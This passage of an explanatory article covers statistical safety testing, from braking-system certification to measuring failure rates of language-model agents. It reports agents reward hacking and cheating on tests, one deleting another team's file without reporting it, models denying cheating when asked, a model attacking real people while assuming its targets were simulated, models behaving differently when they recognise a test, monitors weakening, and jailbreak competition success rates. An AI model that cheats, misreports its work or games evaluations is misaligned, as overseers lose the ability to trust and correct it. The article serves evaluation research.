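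They compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, where society tolerates some deaths for the sake of mobility. In their view, engineers should not make that choice alone, and the authority should publish its reasons so that people can dispute them. Anyone able to run the system could check such a certificate by repeating the test, without seeing the code or weights, and a worse result would overturn the certificate. Developers would have to repeat the test after any significant update.

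Their case study is the emergency braking system mentioned earlier, whose camera has to detect pedestrians. They set δ at one failure in a billion hours of operation and divide it among glare, lens scratches and electronic noise. For example, suppose noise is always present, glare affects 5% of driving time and scratches 1%. The authority could then allow failure rates of 0.4, 8 and 20 in a billion hours respectively, because

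0.4 + 0.05 × 8 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.

The case study contains no measurements, yet Levy and Perl conclude that the method, applied to a braking system, "produces a concrete, auditable certificate".

The units also do not match, because the limit is a rate per hour and gRoMA estimates the share of altered images that cause errors. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If one wrong image were enough to cause a failure, the permitted share of errors would be about 3 in 100 trillion. If the brakes failed only after a run of wrong images, the permitted share could be higher, but calculating it would require knowing how errors cluster. gRoMA also leaves out images that the network gets wrong before any alteration.

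Levy and Perl raise several objections themselves. The tools are academic and have had little industrial use. An authority might choose variations that omit the real hazards, and random sampling might miss a narrow weak spot, so a dangerous system could receive a certificate. They also worry about rejecting good systems, because the inequality gRoMA relies on is very conservative. To support a 1% bound at 95% confidence, gRoMA would need about 18,400 images even if every one received a perfect score, compared with 299 failure-free trials under the binomial model.

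The first half of the proposal does not depend on the second. An authority could publish a limit and a list of input classes, then judge systems by counting failures in each class. This would suit the freeway case better, because a lane closed off with cones looks too different from an open lane for any amount of added noise or glare to have tested for it.

### Putting test results into an assurance case

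A failure rate becomes evidence for safety only through an argument that the test was relevant, and that argument belongs in the assurance case. Here is how Waymo might support an invented claim, that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closed work zones on California's freeways:

| What has to be true | Possible evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The test closures resemble those that the cars will meet | Road agencies' records of past closures | The tests include too little night work |
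| The trials are independent | One result per closure, however many cars meet it | One contractor set up many of the closures in the same way |
| Testers notice every entry | Checks of video against the closure records | Some closures are missing from the records |
| The tested software is the software in use | Version records | A later update changes how the car reacts to cones |
| The failure rate is below the limit | 2,995 closures without an entry | The testers were lucky |

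The 95% confidence level covers only the last row. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the first four rows are true, and 99% sure that, if they are, the failure rate is below the limit. The assessor can then be only about 89% sure of the claim (0.90 × 0.99), unless there is some other reason to believe it. More failure-free trials could bring the 99% close to 100%, but overall confidence would never exceed 90%. Checking the closure records thoroughly enough to raise the 90% to 97% would bring overall confidence to 96%.

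For example, an almost identical version of the eye-disease detector found 97% of cases in a laboratory study. In the clinics the detector found 87%, so its miss rate was about four times as high. Abràmoff and colleagues had expected a fall, which they attribute to less skilled photography, a more demanding oracle and a less selective choice of patients. Adding more laboratory images would have narrowed the confidence interval around 97% without revealing the effect of these differences.

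### Releasing a system in stages

A system can be accepted in stages, with a decision at each one. A developer can move from simulation to roads with a safety driver, then to a few driverless cars, and then to a larger fleet. Zhao and colleagues note that even the first tests on public roads require some earlier confidence that the car is safe, because the tests put people at risk. Safe operation at each stage can then support a move to a somewhat larger one, as in the confidence bootstrapping described earlier.

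A staged release also needs stopping conditions, preferably written before anyone has a commercial reason to dispute them. They can lead to the same two mistakes. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 independent closures a month, and the limit is again 1 entry in 1,000.

| True rate of entry | Average entries per month | Chance of at least one in a month | Chance of at least three in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
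| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 8% |
| 1 in 200 | 5 | 99% | 88% |

If the regulator suspended the fleet after any entry into a closure, it would catch a bad system quickly, but it would also have about a 70% chance of suspending a very good one within a year. Waiting for three entries in a month would nearly eliminate false alarms, but a system whose entry rate is five times the limit would enter several closures before the regulator suspended it. When one failure could kill a road crew, suspending after any entry may be justified despite the false alarms. A compromise is to withdraw the system from freeways after one entry and from all roads only after several.

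Regulators also need conditions for letting a system return. The DMV wants Waymo to prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but the conditions Potter reports include no failure rate or date. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, who can intervene when a car meets a closure. If the test cars met 20 independent closures a day and entered none, Waymo would need about five months to show, with 95% confidence, that they enter fewer than 1 in 1,000.

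## Do these methods work for language models and agents?

Hawkins could describe a traffic-sign detector's surroundings with six conditions. Nobody can make such a list for a language model, because its users can type anything. Many language models also work as *agents*, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or using websites. An agent may take hundreds of actions in one run, and each action can change its next input.

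The definition of failure probability still applies to language models and agents once engineers have chosen what counts as one trial. If an agent broke a rule in 1 in 10,000 actions, and its errors were independent, about 5% of its 500-action runs would include a violation. Real errors cluster, so scoring whole runs is safer than scoring single actions.

### Two layers of chance

Chance decides which prompt arrives, and then, because models usually pick tokens partly at random, which answer the model gives. F(x) is therefore the share of runs on prompt x that fail, and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. (Rounding differences can make it so even at temperature zero.)

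Two chatbots can both fail in 1% of runs but differ in which prompts they fail on. A consistent one fails every time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, while an erratic one fails 1% of the time on every prompt. Running a single prompt 10,000 times would measure the erratic chatbot's failure rate well, but would give either 0% or 100% for the consistent one.

Suppose testers draw n prompts at random and run each one m times. For a given prompt, the average of m runs differs from F(x) by chance, with variance F(x)(1 − F(x))/m. F(x) itself also varies from prompt to prompt. Adding the two variances and dividing by n gives the variance of the estimated failure rate:

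V/n + W/(nm).

Here V is the variance of F(x) between prompts, and W is the average of F(x)(1 − F(x)). More runs per prompt shrink only the second term, so the variance cannot fall below V/n. Reducing it further requires more prompts.

V and W add up to p(1 − p), the variance of a single run on a random prompt. The correlation between two runs of the same prompt is ρ = V ÷ (p(1 − p)), which is 1 for the consistent chatbot and 0 for the erratic one. This correlation determines the design effect, as it did earlier for video frames. For example, if 1,000 runs are split evenly over 25 scenarios, with 40 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5. The 1,000 runs then estimate p about as precisely as 49 independent runs would. A million runs over the same 25 scenarios would only match 50 independent runs.

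Repeat runs can still be good value, because running a scenario is usually much cheaper than writing one. If a new scenario costs A and each run costs B, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from

m = √(A·W ÷ (B·V)).

If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, results vary as much between scenarios as between runs of one scenario. In that case, if a scenario costs $500 to write and $5 per run, testers should run each one about ten times.

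*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this kind of analysis to language models when developers often published scores without error bars. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger, unseen population. Many tests ask several questions about the same passage of text, and allowing for this can more than triple the standard error. Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, because if both tend to get the same questions wrong, much of the chance variation cancels out.

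Error bars based on the bell curve are unreliable when failures are rare. If a model did not fail in any of 25 scenarios, the estimated standard error of its failure rate would be zero. If each scenario counted as one trial, the binomial upper bound on that rate would be about 11%, however many times the testers had run each scenario.

### What does a cheating rate describe?

Agents sometimes take a forbidden shortcut or trick the scoring program instead of doing the task, which researchers call "reward hacking" or cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes cheating rates for 20 models, each averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

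*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes test scenarios in 11 environments, and testers repeat each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Chance cannot explain the difference between the best and worst models, because the standard error on 62.8% would be less than 10 percentage points even if all the variation came from the choice of scenarios. Smaller differences are less certain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. That interval excludes both GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%, but those scores have their own margins of error.

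An average over 25 scenarios can also describe very different behaviour. An agent could average 0.8% by cheating in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the others, or by cheating in 0.8% of its runs in every scenario. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never elsewhere would average only 4%. The average is therefore a poor guide for someone whose work resembles that one scenario.

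Gray Swan's researchers wrote the 25 scenarios rather than drawing them at random from the work that agents do for customers, so the rate describes only those scenarios or, at most, the kinds of situation these researchers tend to write. If 1 customer task in 50 offered a comparable temptation, and agents never cheated on the others, a model that cheats 62.8% of the time in the scenarios would cheat on about 1.3% of customer tasks. The share of customer tasks that offer such a temptation matters as much as the cheating rate, but the tracker does not include an estimate of it.

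Other tests of the same models give quite different rates. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tentatively reports that, on a benchmark still in development, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Nearly all of Fable's cheating came from two environments. Gray Swan's rate was 4.1% for both models.

Cheating rates also depend on task difficulty. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks and found that models with near-zero cheating rates on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Simple protections for the test environment cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

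The instructions can matter just as much. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Under these instructions, the average cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, another set of cybersecurity tasks. Differences in models and detection methods may explain much of that gap.

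An input class for an agent has to specify the instructions, tools, permissions and difficulty as well as the task. If a developer changes the standing instructions after testing, every input changes too.

### When another model is the judge

Someone has to decide whether each run failed, but reading thousands of long transcripts takes too many people. Testers therefore often use a second language model as the oracle. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared such judges with human reviewers on programming tasks where agents could cheat, such as by editing the test files. The judges were highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases. Adding hidden tests of the agents' programs improved detection only slightly.

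Even a good judge can badly distort a low rate. If it detects a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share a of good runs, the rate it reports is

r = s·p + a·(1 − p), so p = (r − a) ÷ (s − a).

Suppose the judge detects 90% of cheating and flags 2% of honest runs. A true rate of 62.8% would appear as 57.3%, which is close enough for most purposes. A true rate of 0.8% would appear as 2.7%, more than three times too high, because most of the flagged runs would be honest. Testers can correct for this with the formula, but they need to know the false-alarm rate precisely. If it were 1% instead of 2%, the same reported rate of 2.7% would imply a true rate of 1.9%.

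To estimate s and a, people have to check a random sample of the judge's decisions, including runs that it passed. These checkers can make mistakes too. When peralice skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, they looked like false alarms, but a closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers used in its own code.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for using a judge. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and all five cheated. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports cheating rates from 7.8% to 14.1%, the highest being 67 of 475 runs for GPT-5.4. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit it when asked. Examining their written reasoning did not reveal all the cheating either.

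For very rare failures, the main danger is that the judge misses them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth in a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but that the scan had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter that flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

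Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The first figure covers cybersecurity tests in which the company believed the model could have reached the internet. The second includes a huge number of transcripts from settings where a break-in was much less likely. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary users. The filter also left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If people checked 3,000 of these at random and found no incident, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate would be about 0.1%, which would still allow some 470,000 missed incidents. The case for a much lower number depends on break-ins leaving traces, such as internet addresses, that the filter can find.

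### Outputs too rare to see in a test

A harmful answer that appears once in a million conversations will probably not appear in a test of 10,000, but a service that handles a billion conversations will produce about a thousand of them. Researchers have tried two main ways of estimating such rates from small tests.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating how often a randomly generated prompt would make a small model, with up to four layers, output a particular rare token. The model always chose its highest-scoring token, so the only randomness came from the prompt. They ran about four billion prompts to establish the true probabilities, which lay between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

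Importance sampling, guided by a search for prompts that produce the rare token, worked best. A second approach fits a curve to the model's internal scores on ordinary prompts and extrapolates it, much as RoMA does with confidence scores. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. Both approaches need access to the model's internals and an exact mathematical description of the prompt distribution. Nobody has such a description for real users' prompts.

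Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start instead from a sample of queries and extrapolate to the much larger number that a model will receive in use. Their method has four steps:

1. For each query, estimate the probability p that the model gives the harmful output. If the output is a specific text, multiplying the model's probabilities for its tokens gives p directly, even when p is far too small to measure by repeated runs.
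2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each score, and fit a straight line to the highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that this line should be nearly straight for many distributions.
4. Extend the line to the point where the share is 1 in N. This is the predicted score of the worst query among N.

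Suppose the worst of 1,000 queries has a one-in-a-million (1 in 10^6) chance of producing the harmful output, and the tenth worst has a one-in-a-billion (1 in 10^9) chance. The exponent falls from 9 to 6 between the tenth worst query and the worst. A straight line means that the exponent shrinks by the same factor, 1.5, with every tenfold increase in queries.

| Queries | Chance of harm on the worst query |
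|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7% |

Running each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly reveal nothing, but the method predicts a real danger over a million queries. Jones and colleagues found they could forecast several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

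The forecast is sensitive to a few extreme queries. If the tenth-worst query had a chance of 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in a billion, the prediction for a million queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%. If that chance were 1 in 10 billion, the prediction would rise to about 5%. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample, so it would miss a new kind of request that spreads after release.

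Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke (2026), in *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, had the same difficulty estimating the cost of agents' mistakes. In 25,400 coding sessions at the testing organisation Apollo Research, the costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the estimated cost. The two curves that fit the data best had different tails. When extrapolated to 10,000 times as many sessions, the costliest session would typically cost about $10,000 under one curve and about $760,000 under the other. A failure rate counts a ten-dollar mistake and a million-dollar mistake equally, so a developer could reduce the number of failures and still increase the total harm.

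### Models that recognise tests

A language model may pick up clues that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result, whereas a stop-sign network processes an image the same way whether or not the image is part of a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.

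Considering that it might be in a test does not always change what a model does, but sometimes it seems to. In one of peralice's environments, designed to tempt agents, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was one environment in a quick study, but it suggests that a test Fable 5.2 recognised could understate its cheating almost fivefold.

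Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model only that it was being tested did not significantly change its performance. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its performance substantially, while a false purpose had the opposite effect.

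Engineers therefore cannot apply a standard correction to test results, because they may not even know which direction to correct in. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the safety report for Mythos 5.2 on this point. Anthropic's automated audits indicated that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, but according to cheema the report gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

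A statistical claim can be much weaker if the model considers that it might be in a test. Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent test runs without a failure, but considers this possibility in 960 of them. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. An assessor who distrusts those 960 runs has only 40 left, and the bound rises to about 7%. Even those 40 are not a random sample of real use, because they include only runs in which the model did not consider that it might be in a test, perhaps because the tasks were simple.

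A model can also wrongly treat a real situation as a test. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This is consistent with the definition of failure used for other systems, which depends on the output regardless of the reason for it.

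The most direct remedy is to measure behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during deployment and "deployment simulation" alongside fixed tests. Developers can also replay recorded requests through a new model before release, which works well for single answers. With an agent, the recording stops being useful once the new model acts differently from the old one, because nobody knows how the website or the customer would have responded. From then on the testers need a simulator, which the model may also detect.

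One weakness of monitoring real use is that it needs a reliable oracle. Monitors commonly read an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes before acting. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AISI researchers, reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A fall in detected failures could therefore mean that the agents have improved or that the monitors have got worse.

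### Attackers choose the inputs

Fog is unaffected by a network's failures, but people who want a language model to do something harmful look for prompts that work and reuse them. The operational profile Q(x) then depends on F(x), so past input frequencies are weak evidence about future ones.

In March and April 2025, participants in a public competition made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). Every agent failed at least once (The Decoder, *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*). An attacker can keep trying, so this average is less reassuring than it might be for a system that receives random inputs.

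In Gray Swan's competition of November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to attack models, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 people had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each, so the attempts were far from independent. Many of the others may have made only a few attempts, but skill and the reuse of successful attacks must also have mattered. The 2.8% rate describes these participants, using the methods they knew that month. Against the most resistant model, 0.3% of attempts succeeded. That rate would give someone who made 1,000 attempts a 95% chance of succeeding at least once only if the attempts were independent.

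Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, says that 15% to 50% of attacks found in such competitions also work on other models. Zou also warns that fixed tests, which do not adapt to the model's defences, create a false sense of security. A model may resist every attack in last year's test because its developers trained it on those attacks.

To assess the risk from attackers, testers can search for the worst case instead of estimating an average. As with simulated crashes, finding a failure does not show how often it will occur. If the testers find none, that shows only that they could not find one with the time and tools they had. To make a statistical claim, engineers can count each attacker as a trial. If 299 people, chosen at random from a defined group and working separately for a day each, all fail, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of that group could succeed in a day.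 The claim would no longer hold once someone published a method that worked.

### Claims that tests can support

Statistical claims about language models are possible, but the conditions attached to them are stricter than for a camera on a road. Here are four claims that a company might want to make about an agent that answers customers' questions and can issue refunds:

| Claim | What would support it |
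|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations leads to a wrong refund | 2,995 conversations from real use without a failure, each with a different randomly chosen customer, and people to check the judge |
| The new version makes fewer mistakes than the old one on 200 standard cases | Repeated runs of both versions on the same 200 cases |
| Fewer than 1% of skilled fraudsters could obtain a refund within a day | 299 separate attackers from that group, none of whom succeeds |
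| The agent will never refund more than $100 without approval | A conventional program that blocks larger refunds |

The claim about ordinary conversations holds only while the model, its instructions and the mix of customers stay the same. The comparison of versions is the easiest claim to support. It covers only the 200 cases, so the testers need no operational profile, and more runs help. However, the comparison may not predict which version will do better with customers.

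Testing cannot show that an agent will never do something, so the last claim relies on a restriction on what the agent can do, like the program that rejects unsafe altitudes. Engineers still have to confirm that the restriction is in place. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.
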